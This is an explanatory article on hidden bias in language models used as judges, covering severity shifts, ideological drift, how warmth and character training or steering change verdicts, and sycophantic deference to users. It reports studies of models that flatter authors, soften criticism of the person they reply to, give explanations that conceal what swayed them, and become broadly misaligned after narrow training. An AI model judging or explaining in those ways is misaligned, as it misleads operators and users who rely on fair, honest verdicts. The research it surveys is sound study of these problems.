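# Hidden bias in language models used to judge content: deference, house style and ideological drift

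## What a judge model is and how its verdicts can go wrong

A judge model is a language model used to score, rank, label or filter content. The operator, the person or organisation that deploys it, wants its verdicts to depend on a particular quality, such as whether an essay answers the question, whether a post breaks a platform's rules, or which of two chatbot answers helps more. That quality is the criterion, and the rubric is its written version, usually with a description of each score level. Judge models are cheap and fast, and operators now use them for work that teachers, moderators and reviewers used to do. But their verdicts can also depend on things the criterion leaves out, such as tone, politics or what the person asking seems to want.

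A newspaper might have a model rate readers' letters from 0 to 10 for quality of argument, regardless of the position they take. Suppose two letters have the same structure, the same kind of evidence and equally clean prose, but one argues for rent control and the other against it. If the letter against rent control scores lower, its politics lowered the score, because nothing else differs.

In a similar test, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*) asked seven models to rate the quality of well-written essays that had the same structure but different conclusions. When the conclusion was a harmful stereotype, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model) scored the essay 2.76 points lower. Google's Gemma 2 9B deducted 3.40 points and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B only 0.24, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Gubelmann and Karray, in *Assessing Reliability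 and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements*, tested for partisan bias with pairs of logically equivalent inferences whose conclusions favour the left in one case and the right in the other. A model that labels the two differently cannot be following the logic.

### What a judge receives and returns

The operator's prompt contains instructions, the criterion or rubric, the content to be judged, and a required format for the answer. As the Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* points out, the model reads the content in the same context as the instructions, so the wording of a letter can affect how the model applies the rubric to it.

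In single-item scoring, the judge is given one item and returns a number. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this setup with a rubric, a fixed scale with a lowest and highest allowed score, and a "frozen" judge, meaning one whose parameters stay fixed during the task. The aim is to match the score a human rater would give. The scale can be a plain 0 to 10, as in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), or more elaborate. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), models graded practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five competencies, each worth 0 to 200 points in steps of 40.

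In pairwise comparison, the judge is given two items and picks one. A prompt in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) requires exactly one of the labels A, B or tie. Many operators also want a short written reason for the choice. Yes/no labelling reduces the output to a single bit. For example, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) pairs an online post with a reply and has the model return true if the reply would change the poster's view and false if it would not.

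### Where operators use judges

Many of the documented cases come from education. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) deals with national exams in a small language, for which human markers are scarce. Nagl (2026) reviewed the evidence on law exams in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* and concluded that it supports using a judge model to give practice feedback and assist examiners, but not to replace them where the grade counts.

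Platforms use judge models in content moderation to decide what falls under terms such as "hate speech". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) also describes an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to comply with a state law. Instead of reviewing each book by hand, the district had ChatGPT screen its whole library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts".

In science, language models now write entire peer reviews. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, changed the author details on submissions and found that the reviews favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. Researchers have also had models score the quality of published articles from title and abstract alone. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) examines this practice for bias between topics. The University of Zurich lists screening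 job applications as another everyday use of language models.

AI developers themselves use judge models heavily, to filter training data and to score other models. For example, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compared the verdicts of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 on whether pairs of answers to political requests were even-handed.

### How training shapes a judge

In most of the uses above, the operator sends a general-purpose model a grading prompt, so whatever training did to the model's writing is also present when it grades.

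A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. From this it learns grammar, facts and which opinions tend to go with which words. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests. Developers show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and collect preference ratings, in which people or other models pick the better of two answers. They train a reward model to predict those preferences as a score, then use that score to train the language model further. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the preference pairs directly. A reward model is itself a judge, and it passes its biases on to every model trained with its scores.

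Developers may add character training, which rewards answers that show chosen traits, such as warmth or caution. Together, these stages give the model a house style, meaning a recognisable tone, format and character.

Zahraei and colleagues tested one family of open models, Tulu 3, after each stage of training. They asked the models to rate, from 1 to 7, the persuasiveness of one-sentence claims that contain no argument. Human raters gave a 1 to both "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" and the same sentence with "cannot", but models rated the true version much higher. For misinformation claims under one prompt wording, the gap between true and false versions was 2.44 points after supervised fine-tuning, 3.29 after DPO, and 3.14 after a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. The researchers attribute the gap to the training data rather than the optimisation method, but the comparison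 can't separate the two because both change from stage to stage.

Because a true claim may really be more persuasive than a false one, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, about whom there are no facts. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,002 documents praising him. The model's persuasiveness rating for the bare sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents reversed the pattern. These are extreme examples, and the average shifts were between about 1 and 1.7 points. The training also repeated the documents far more than is usual, 40 times in one run and up to 500 times in the other. Still, the experiment shows that training on opinions about a subject can be enough to change how a model grades arguments about it.

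### A simple equation for a verdict

A rough equation keeps the possible causes apart:

score = a + b·Q + c·S + d·V + error

Q is the item's merit under the criterion. S is how closely the item matches the judge's house style. V is how far the item agrees with a person's wishes or with the values the judge learned in training. The coefficients b, c and d set how strongly the score responds to Q, S and V. The constant a is the judge's general leniency, and the error is the part of the score that changes when the same judge scores the same item again. Other irrelevant features, such as an author's university, would each need their own term.

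If the criterion covers neither style nor agreement, c and d should both be zero, and a non-zero value for either is bias. Drift is a change in c or d from one version of the judge to the next.

Nobody observes Q directly, so *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* suggests using the mean or most common score from a large group of human experts as a stand-in. It counts any systematic departure from that score as bias, which would include a judge that is equally harsh to everyone. Separating a from c and d is still worthwhile because they have different consequences and remedies.

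Go back to the two letters. Let both have Q = 6, with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and let V be +1 for the letter that the judge's training favours and −1 for the other. With d = 0.8 the scores are 6.8 and 5.2. Now the vendor updates the model:

| What changes | Favoured letter | Other letter | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| a falls from 0 to −1 (severity shift) | 5.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
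| d rises from 0.8 to 1.2 (differential shift) | 7.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 6.0 |

The differential shift in the last row is a case of ideological drift because it follows political lines while the rubric stays the same. It also leaves the average unchanged.

Real judges differ widely in severity. Sunkavalli had 12 models grade the same 977 Brazilian essays on a 1,000-point scale. The most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human reference, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below it. On a set of English essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, and the models by 15 to 33%. Updates change severity too. Under the same rubric, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays an average of 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. An operator can correct most of this by having people score a sample of essays and subtracting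 the average difference from the model's scores.

A severity shift can still do unequal harm where there is a cut-off. Suppose the newspaper prints every letter that scores 5 or more. It prints both letters before the update but only the favoured one after the severity shift, although both lost one point. Something similar may have happened in a study by the testing organisation ETS. FutureEd reports that human raters gave 732 essays the top score of 6 and GPT-4o gave it to three, which might have hurt Asian American students in particular, many of whom had earned 6s from the human raters. The researchers had shown the model no graded examples, so some of that severity may be easy to remove.

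The straight line in the equation also breaks down here, because a judge that avoids the top of the scale has a smaller b there than elsewhere. Sunkavalli found that models compressed the range of scores on two of four English essay sets, raising weak essays relative to strong ones. They did not compress it on another set, and they widened it on the last.

In a pairwise comparison the judge's leniency drops out. Subtract one score from the other and a disappears:

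difference = b·(Q₁ − Q₂) + c·(S₁ − S₂) + d·(V₁ − V₂) + error

Subtracting one item's score from another's does not remove the effects of style and agreement if the items differ in them. Researchers sometimes rely too much on this subtraction. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses three judge models to place answers on a left–right scale, and assumes that any judge bias is roughly constant across conditions and so cancels when they are compared. That is reasonable for a fixed offset added to every score. But the conditions are meant to change the answers' political stance, and if a judge's scoring depends on stance, the measured shift would be too large or too small.

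Adding more judges helps only if their biases differ. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), four models differed considerably in strictness, but all rated Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, as more biased than Wikipedia. A real difference between the encyclopedias would explain that agreement, but a bias shared by the four models would explain it equally well. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously. Its three judges, picked to span the political range, agreed closely, but on average they scored a deliberately balanced text 15.5 points to the left of zero.

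Random error can be large, but it is the least worrying term because averaging repeated calls shrinks it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate over repeated runs ranged from 0% on some questions to 46% on one about coding. Averaging does not change a, c or d. In Sunkavalli's data, one or two calls per essay already gave a consistent score, and further calls made the score more precise but still wrong.

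### Why the operator may not notice

The rubric is the thing an operator can read, and it does not change when c or d does.

A judge's stated reasons are not much of a guide to what swayed it either. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed six models pairs of answers with made-up labels, such as a date of 1950 on one and 2025 on the other, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On creative writing, the swap moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, and its explanations never mentioned the date. On factual answers, GPT-4o's choices moved by 30 points, also without a mention. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the date in about half of their explanations on the factual set, but it still swayed them. These models are now old and each test used only 100 pairs, so the exact figures matter less than the mismatch between verdict and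 explanation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Kumar (2026) found the same mismatch with summaries. Explanations followed the labels rather than the text, though less so when the judge had to produce its evidence before stating a preference.

A judge model's error is sometimes visible in its written reasoning. Zahraei and colleagues read the reasoning behind inflated scores for their one-sentence claims. In 88% of cases, the judge wrote that the claim had no evidence, then justified a high score on the grounds that the claim was true. A reader who agrees with the claim could easily accept that reasoning.

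Operators mostly validate a judge by how often it agrees with people, but that figure can hold steady while errors move from one kind of content to another. All 12 of Sunkavalli's judges correlated with the human scores to nearly the same degree, between .47 and .56, although 219 points separated the harshest from the most lenient. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evaluators are Biased across Languages*, gave reward models and prompted judges the same content in different languages, and found that high accuracy in pairwise comparisons did not guarantee language-neutral scores. Some changes do show up in agreement figures. Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would shift severity while leaving agreement with humans intact, and was wrong in four cases out of five. But a drop in agreement does not show which way the scores moved, or for whom.

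A judge model's bias towards polished style can also go unnoticed because polish looks like merit to people too. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) found in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* that informal or non-native phrasing lowered essay scores but barely affected maths scores. An operator may have trouble telling how much of the essay penalty was intended under the rubric.

### When values belong in the verdict

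Some criteria ask for a value judgement. A moderator cannot apply a rule against hate speech without a view of what counts as hateful, and when the operator has asked for that view, agreement with it is part of Q. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to settle on one reading of a contested term to be useful. They object when the model's own values replace the operator's and the result passes for neutral.

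A wrong verdict can be hard to tell from a reasonable one when the rubric is ambiguous. Anthropic found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of political answers as even-handed when one of them only acknowledged that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs down for unequal substance. Both readings are defensible under a prompt that doesn't say how to grade such pairs.

Under German examination law, as Nagl explains, each examiner may set their own standards for a task but must apply them to every exam paper alike. This is a workable standard for judge models too. A newspaper that wants letters friendly to tenants may say so in its rubric. But if the rubric asks for good argument and the judge scores letters higher for being friendly to tenants, the judge is biased, even if the editor is on the tenants' side.

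## How training for a tone or character changes verdicts

Developers who retune a chatbot to sound friendlier usually mean to change only its manner. It is hard to say how retuning affects the model's verdicts when operators also use it for grading, because most experiments have tested how retuned models answer questions, and only a few have examined how they score other work.

### How lessons in tone can reach judgement

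Examples that teach a model a tone can also teach it other habits. Suppose a student asks whether an essay's thesis is clear, and the plain reply is "No, it only appears in the last paragraph." A warmer version might be "You've put so much work into this, and your thesis really comes through by the end!" The warmer version keeps the location of the thesis but leaves out the "no". A model trained on thousands of such replies can learn to use friendly words, to soften bad news, or both, because either habit helps it predict the training text.

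Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tried to change the tone of chatbot replies without changing their content. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in the voice of a close, supportive friend and to preserve every fact. But they also told it to reassure users and validate their feelings, and a reply that validates how someone feels about a situation often accepts their account of it too.

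Fine-tuning also can't confine a lesson to one kind of text, because a model has no separate set of weights for tone. Ibrahim and colleagues trained four of their five models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

W′ = W + (α/r)·B·A

W is one of the model's original weight matrices, and A and B are two thin matrices that training adjusts. The rank r sets how thin they are, and α scales the correction they add to W. The model applies this correction to every input, so an essay to be graded passes through the same altered layers as a request for comfort.

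Whether the correction changes a verdict depends on how much the model's internal representation of warmth overlaps with its representations of other traits, such as compliance. Researchers can estimate a direction for warmth by subtracting the model's average internal activity on neutral prompts from its average on prompts that call for warmth, and can find a direction for compliance in a similar way. If the angle between the two is θ, a push of size m towards warmth also moves the model m·cos θ towards compliance, which is zero only when the directions are at right angles. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found tentative signs of such an overlap. The overlap was smaller when the training data paired warm replies with disagreeable users, so the side effects of warmth seem to depend partly on which users the model learns to be warm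 to.

A writing style also suggests what kind of person is writing. In pretraining text, people who write sarcastically probably hold different attitudes, on average, from people who write kindly. Training a model on sarcastic replies may therefore change its attitudes as well as its tone, because adopting a character already learned in pretraining could require a smaller change to the model than learning the style on its own.

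These routes would affect different parts of the equation for a verdict. A judge that softens bad news has a higher *a*, so it is more generous to everyone. A judge that has learned to go along with people has a higher *d*. If fine-tuning makes a model forget some of what it knew, *b* falls because the judge is worse at telling good work from bad.

### The warmth experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote the replies, and the researchers fine-tuned five models on the new versions: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o itself. They used the models as they were after two passes through the data, since further training added little warmth. To measure warmth, they used GPT-2, a much older language model, to compute how much more probable a reply is after words like "My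 friend said" than after "The stranger said".

They then gave the original and the warm models questions with checkable answers. The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia, and by 7.4 on average. The original models had got between 4% and 35% wrong, so the relative increase was large, at about 60%. (The paper's abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages for plain questions.)

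The gap also depended on what else the user had written. Warm models' error rates exceeded the originals' by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and by 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model, compared with 6.8 for the plain question in the same analysis. Both kinds of model did worse when the user added a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The gap was then 11 points, or 12.1 if the user also expressed an emotion. Agreeing with such beliefs is sycophancy towards a person in the conversation. Many grading prompts contain only a rubric and an essay, with no such person, so the figures for plain questions are probably the better guide to an ordinary judge.

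Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models' replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877 for the original models, but allowing for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, except that Llama 8B scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU after warmth training.

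An operator who checked a new version on those two benchmarks would mostly have seen nothing wrong. But the benchmarks also differed in format. They had models pick an option or work out a number, while the main experiment had them write free answers, with more randomness in word choice. A judge that returns a number from 0 to 10 is arguably closer to the benchmark format. Warmth may mostly harm what a model writes at length, in which case its verdicts would be safer than its answers. The experiment can't settle this because it didn't have the warm models grade anything.

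In the most informative control, the researchers had GPT-4o make the replies in the same conversations terse and neutral, then fine-tuned Qwen 32B and Llama 70B on the results with the same settings. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above the originals' rates to 13 points below, and were nearly always lower than those of the warm models. This suggests that warmth, rather than fine-tuning on these conversations in itself, made the warm models worse.

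GPT-4o marked the free answers, so the study depends on a judge model that might itself be biased by warm prose. The researchers compared its marks with human ones on 235 answers from the four question sets, which gives some protection against this. They also compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals by hand, enough to catch frequent changes of content but not occasional ones.

### Warmth or forgetting

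The cold control doesn't show the effect of fine-tuning on the original, unaltered conversations. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They suspected that training any model on long chats with ChatGPT would make it somewhat worse at answering short factual questions.

They rebuilt the training set with 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as before, and made three versions of it. One kept the original replies, one used Ibrahim and colleagues' warm rewriting throughout, and one varied the tone by subject. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model on each version. The table shows their average accuracy, in per cent, over three question sets that both teams used (trivia, misconceptions and medicine).

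| Model | Before fine-tuning | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone varied by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3 | 62.0 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.3 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 55.3 |

Fine-tuning on the original replies, with no rewriting, lowered scores by 4 to 9 points. Warm rewriting lowered them by another 1.7 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen, which could easily be chance, and raised them by 3.7 for DeepSeek. On this evidence, an experimenter who compared only the first and third columns of figures would blame warmth for losses that came mostly from the conversations.

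Warmth appears to be to blame when warm models are compared with cold ones, but mostly not when they are compared with models trained on unaltered replies. Both results could be right. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, using a small training set. Shi and colleagues trained smaller models, at least two of them with 8 billion parameters, on far more conversations, so forgetting could more easily have hidden a modest effect of tone. Terseness may also improve accuracy and offset some forgetting, in which case the cold models were not a neutral comparison.

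The unaltered replies aren't perfectly neutral either. They are old ChatGPT output, whereas a second model rewrote the warm ones and may have improved them in the process. That might explain why the warm DeepSeek model did better than the one trained on the originals. No single experiment has yet compared cold, warm and unaltered replies on the same large models. For now, Ibrahim and colleagues have good evidence that warm training produces less accurate models than cold training, and Shi and colleagues have good evidence that a comparison with the untouched model overstates the effect of warmth.

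Two other results in the reply suggest that tone still matters. One comes from a test of whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. In all three families, models trained to be warm about everything scored worse than models whose tone varied by subject. Llama, for example, scored 42% with uniform warmth and 70% with varied tone. But models trained on replies whose tone was left unaltered scored worst of all.

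Shi and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 4,803 training examples that matched the subjects of the tests. They assigned a direct tone to maths, a firm one to questions that invite sycophancy, a professional one to medicine and a warm one to emotional support. Scores on maths and trivia fell much less than before, as one would expect if mismatched data had caused the earlier losses. Uniform warmth again did worse than varied tone on the test of honesty under pressure. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27% with uniform warmth and to 42% with varied tone. However, this comparison had no version without a tone, and GPT-4o wrote new replies for each tone, so the replies may have differed in substance too.

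In the other result, Shi and colleagues did no training and only instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in everything, yet its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. Forgetting can't explain the drop, because the model's weights didn't change. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found that warm instructions raised error rates, though less consistently than training did. Shi's instructions had mixed effects on Llama 8B, raising its maths score from 39% to 65% but halving its medical reasoning score. Shi and colleagues think the long prompt may have helped Llama to organise its calculations.

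Many operators add a character to a judge themselves, with an opening line such as "You are an experienced examiner." Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, measured how such lines affect ordinary tasks. They took real requests in which a user had assigned a role, such as cardiologist, and made a copy of each without the role. Both versions included the same checkable requirements, such as a word limit, an output format or a fixed closing phrase. With the role, all eight models met these requirements less often, by 17 to 30 points. Six of the eight also gave answers with more expert depth, by roughly 8 to 20 points on the researchers' scale. The study measured answers rather than verdicts, but a judge also has to follow a rubric and return its score in a set form, so an operator who adds an examiner persona to gain expertise may get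 a judge that follows the rubric less closely.

### When a manner brings a character with it

The studies of warmth cover a single trait and mostly measure accuracy. *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) examines whether training one trait changes others. It uses versions of Qwen 2.5 7B that other researchers had trained for 11 different characters, each from a list of 10 to 15 first-person statements. The characters include loving, humorous, mathematical, poetic, sarcastic and, as a deliberate bad case, misaligned (pursuing harmful ends). Each version first learned to prefer the replies of a stronger model that had the list in its prompt, then trained on its own written reflections about its character.

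The researchers scored each of the 11 models against all 11 lists, using Elo, the kind of rating used in chess. The training mostly worked, raising a model's score on the list it had trained on by an average of 156 points over the untrained version. But sarcasm training also raised the misalignment score by 140 points, slightly more than the 115 points from training on misalignment itself. Every kind of training except training for goodness lowered the goodness score, including training to be loving. The model had already learned to be helpful and harmless before this training, so its goodness score had much more room to fall than to rise.

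The link between the sarcastic character and misalignment disappeared when the researchers prompted the model to be sarcastic instead of training it to be. The judges saw the prompted sarcasm as an act, full of irony and mock enthusiasm, but found the trained model's sarcasm quietly harmful. An operator who tests a character by prompting could therefore miss a side effect that appears only after a developer trains it into the model.

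A prompt may not remove a trained character either. The researchers combined three trained characters (loving, sarcastic and misaligned) with prompts for the same three, and scored how the models handled moral dilemmas. Training accounted for 78.5% of the variation in scores and the prompt for 21.5%. The loving model hardly responded to prompts, while a loving prompt undid most of the misaligned model's character. These scores don't measure grading, but if judges behave similarly, telling a kindly model to grade strictly might do less than an operator hopes.

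Researchers have reported that narrower training can have even broader effects. *Side Effects of Character Training* recounts findings by Betley and colleagues and several other groups that models trained on insecure computer code or bad medical advice can become misaligned far outside those subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues suggest that training reaches a broadly bad character more easily than one that is decent in general and bad at one thing. In 2025 Betley and colleagues collected further odd side effects of training on narrow tasks. These findings concern what models write and do, but they make it plausible that a judge's outlook could change even when the training data, unlike Zahraei and colleagues' documents about an invented person, contain nothing about the subject it will judge.

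The sarcasm result does involve verdicts in a roundabout way, because language models produced the scores. The method comes from *EigenBench* (2025). One model in a pool sees two others' replies to a moral dilemma, without their names, and picks the one that better fits the list of traits. The pool here included the trained models themselves, along with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. From these choices the researchers estimate T, a table in which each entry is the trust that one model, as judge, places in another. The final scores t satisfy

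t = t·T

so a model's score is the trust it receives from every judge, weighted by that judge's own score. The Elo figure is a logarithm of t, and a gain of 140 points means that a model holds about 2.2 times as much trust as the untrained one.

This weighting assumes that a model which behaves more in line with some values is also a better judge of them. That seems reasonable for a list of kind traits, but for the misalignment list it gives more weight to the sarcastic and misaligned models' judgments of which replies count as misaligned. *Side Effects of Character Training* concedes that such models may not be good judges of anything, and suggests weighting all judges equally in such cases. The 140 points are therefore less reliable than they look, and the assumption needs testing because it takes for granted that character affects judging.

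### Graders steered towards a trait

Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, tested that effect on graders. They didn't train the characters in. They used activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. For each of seven traits, they collected replies written under instructions to show the trait and replies written under instructions to show its opposite. The difference in average activity between the two sets gives a direction v, and the researchers added a multiple of it at a layer near the middle of the model:

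h′ = h + k·v

Here h is the model's activity at that layer. Setting k = 2 moves the model towards the trait, and k = −2 moves it towards the opposite. The pairs included evil versus good, impolite versus polite, optimistic versus pessimistic, and hallucinating (making things up) versus factual. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b each provided 15 graders, consisting of the unsteered model and two steered versions for each of seven traits.

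The same 45 versions also wrote answers as students, each giving 10 answers to each of 10 short-answer questions in science or English language arts for grades 8 to 10. Every grader marked all 4,500 answers using each question's rubric, so any difference in average score comes from the grader.

Steering changed the average scores of the two Qwen models by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it changed the gpt-oss model's scores much more. When steered towards good, gpt-oss scored answers 0.233 higher than the unsteered version did, or about 0.7 of a point on a question worth 3. When steered towards factual, it scored them 0.101 lower. In all three models, steering towards evil or impolite made grading harsher, and steering towards good or optimistic made it more lenient. Agreement between the models was only moderate, with correlations of .50 to .57, and Wu and Henriksson call the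 shared pattern suggestive.

Steering can also damage a model. In a companion experiment on writing answers, it led to invented evidence and contradictions, and steering Qwen3-4B either toward or away from most traits lowered the quality of its answers. Similar damage may explain some of the change in grading. But damage alone wouldn't make evil graders harsh and good ones lenient, so the trait itself also seems to have had an effect.

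Steering moved scores on the language tasks 2.5 to 3 times as far as scores on the science tasks. For Qwen3-4B, the most lenient and the harshest steered graders were 0.338 apart on an essay about censorship and 0.021 apart on a question about transport across cell membranes. A rubric for the membrane question can list the facts that earn marks, so any grader, lenient or harsh, only has to check whether the answer includes them. A rubric for the censorship essay has to cover how well the writer argues, which leaves the grader to decide what standard to apply. An operator who looked only at the average over all ten questions would have seen the same Qwen3-4B graders differ by less than 0.06.

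Wu and Henriksson also asked whether a steered grader treated some students worse than others. For each grader j and each type of student s, they computed

δ(j, s) = average score from grader j − average score from the unsteered grader

on that student type's answers. An equal δ for every type is a severity shift, and an unequal one is a differential shift. They saw roughly the same shift for all types, and concluded that steering changes a grader's general severity and does not put any type of learner at a particular disadvantage.

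That conclusion is encouraging but rests on little evidence. The paper reports no statistical test of whether the shifts were equal. The learner types were also models steered towards traits such as evil or optimistic, so they provide no evidence about pupils who write in a second language or hold unpopular opinions. Even in the experiment, severity shifted much more in language than in science. This difference does not affect pupils' ranking if they all answer the same questions. But if pupils choose between subjects, or if a prize goes to the highest mark in any subject, a lenient grader favours those who wrote essays.

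The experiment compares each grader with the unsteered model, not with human marks for the same answers, so it can't show which graders were wrong. A harsher grader might have been more accurate. There is some sign of this in gpt-oss, where the version steered towards making things up was lenient by 0.142. Wu and Henriksson suggest that a grader that is less reliable on facts may miss mistakes. They recommend calibrating each steered grader on answers that people have already marked, and their results suggest doing so separately for each kind of task.

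### Judges with a trained character

Steering is a convenient substitute for character training, but developers don't normally release models with a vector added to a middle layer. Garg (2026) tested judges that had been through character training in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Models with different trained characters scored the same stories, and the judge's character shifted the scores. The judges may have differed in severity, as the steered graders did, or disagreed about which stories were better. An average shift alone would not distinguish these explanations.

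Stories are also the kind of content where a judge's character should matter most, if Wu and Henriksson's comparison of subjects applies here. A judge of fiction has few facts to check, and many of the criteria a rubric can include, such as whether an ending is moving, are close to matters of taste. Garg's result is therefore weak evidence about judges that check code or mark chemistry.

Garg was mainly interested in using models to supervise other models. Earlier studies had found that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can, which is a reason to pick a supervisor built from the same base model as the system it watches. But that supervisor might share the system's values and blind spots, and so approve work that an outsider would question. In Garg's experiment, judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family, but judges from the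 same family as the model that wrote the story were no better at recognising its character. At least for stories, then, the experiment did not find the advantage that would justify choosing a supervisor from the same family.

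## When the judge defers to the author or the user

People who ask a judge model for a verdict often give it hints about the verdict they want, along with the rubric and the text. Someone who wants a score for a letter to the newspaper might write "I wrote this" or "I think it's a strong letter", and might answer a score of 5 with "It should be a 7." These remarks don't change the letter, so they shouldn't change its score. A judge that raises the score anyway is sycophantic, meaning that it moves its verdict towards what a person seems to want without a reason in the evidence.

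An objection can also contain a good reason. If the reader points out that the judge overlooked the statistics in the second paragraph, a higher score may be correct. Researchers who study objections therefore have to count how often a model corrects a wrong verdict as well as how often it abandons a right one.

### When the user claims or praises the work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated each request with one added remark, in which the user said they really liked the text, really disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 judged whether each new comment was more positive than the original. The assistants were often more positive when the user liked or had written the text, and more negative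 when the user disliked it.

This experiment measured the tone of comments, not scores. A tutor might reasonably phrase the same criticism more gently for a poem's author, and GPT-4 could have counted that as more positive feedback. Harsher comments on an argument are harder to defend when the only reason for them is that the user dislikes it.

Newer models differ widely in how far they follow a user's opinion. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 models on 349 factual claims, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. For each claim they generated 32 prompts from users who seemed to believe it, doubt it or have no firm view, and they removed prompts that offered new evidence. Judge models estimated how probable the claim seemed to be according to each prompt (v) and each reply (c). The researchers then fitted a line for each claim:

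logit(c) = α + β·logit(v)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the Pander Score is the average β times 100. Suppose a model's reply would imply a 50% chance that a claim is true if the user seemed undecided. If the user seems 90% sure the claim is true, the reply would imply about 65% for a model with a score of 28 and about 82% for a model with a score of 70.

In ordinary conversation, the leading models of August 2026 scored from 1 (Claude Fable 5, indistinguishable from zero) to 28 (Z.ai's GLM-5.2), with GPT-5.6 Sol at 7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 16. All 18 models scored higher when the user gave them a task that assumed the claim was true. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19, Gemini 3.7 Flash to 65 and GLM-5.2 to 70. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered, such as a doctor's request for a report that assumes a patient is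 at no serious risk.

Grading requests are tasks too. When a teacher writes "This is clearly a B essay, so explain the grade", the instruction already contains the verdict, and a model may explain the B even if it would dispute it in conversation. The experiment used factual claims, though, and a model may treat the quality of an essay differently. The ranking of models is also more reliable than their exact scores. Every model scored 6 to 34 points higher on tasks when GPT-5.4-mini was the only judge than when Gemini 3 Flash was.

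### Judging a post and replying to its author

A model can also withhold criticism because the person it would criticise is the reader. Li, Menon and colleagues measured this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), using 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They first asked seven models to comment on "the narrator's actions", using five wordings of the request, and took the majority verdict as each model's independent assessment. They then sent the same posts as ordinary user messages. GPT-4.1 labelled whether each response implied that the poster had acted wrongly, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

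In one post, a juror described recognising the defendant as someone he had disliked at college, keeping quiet about it and pushing the other jurors towards a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when assessing it as an outsider, but when replying to the juror it said that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

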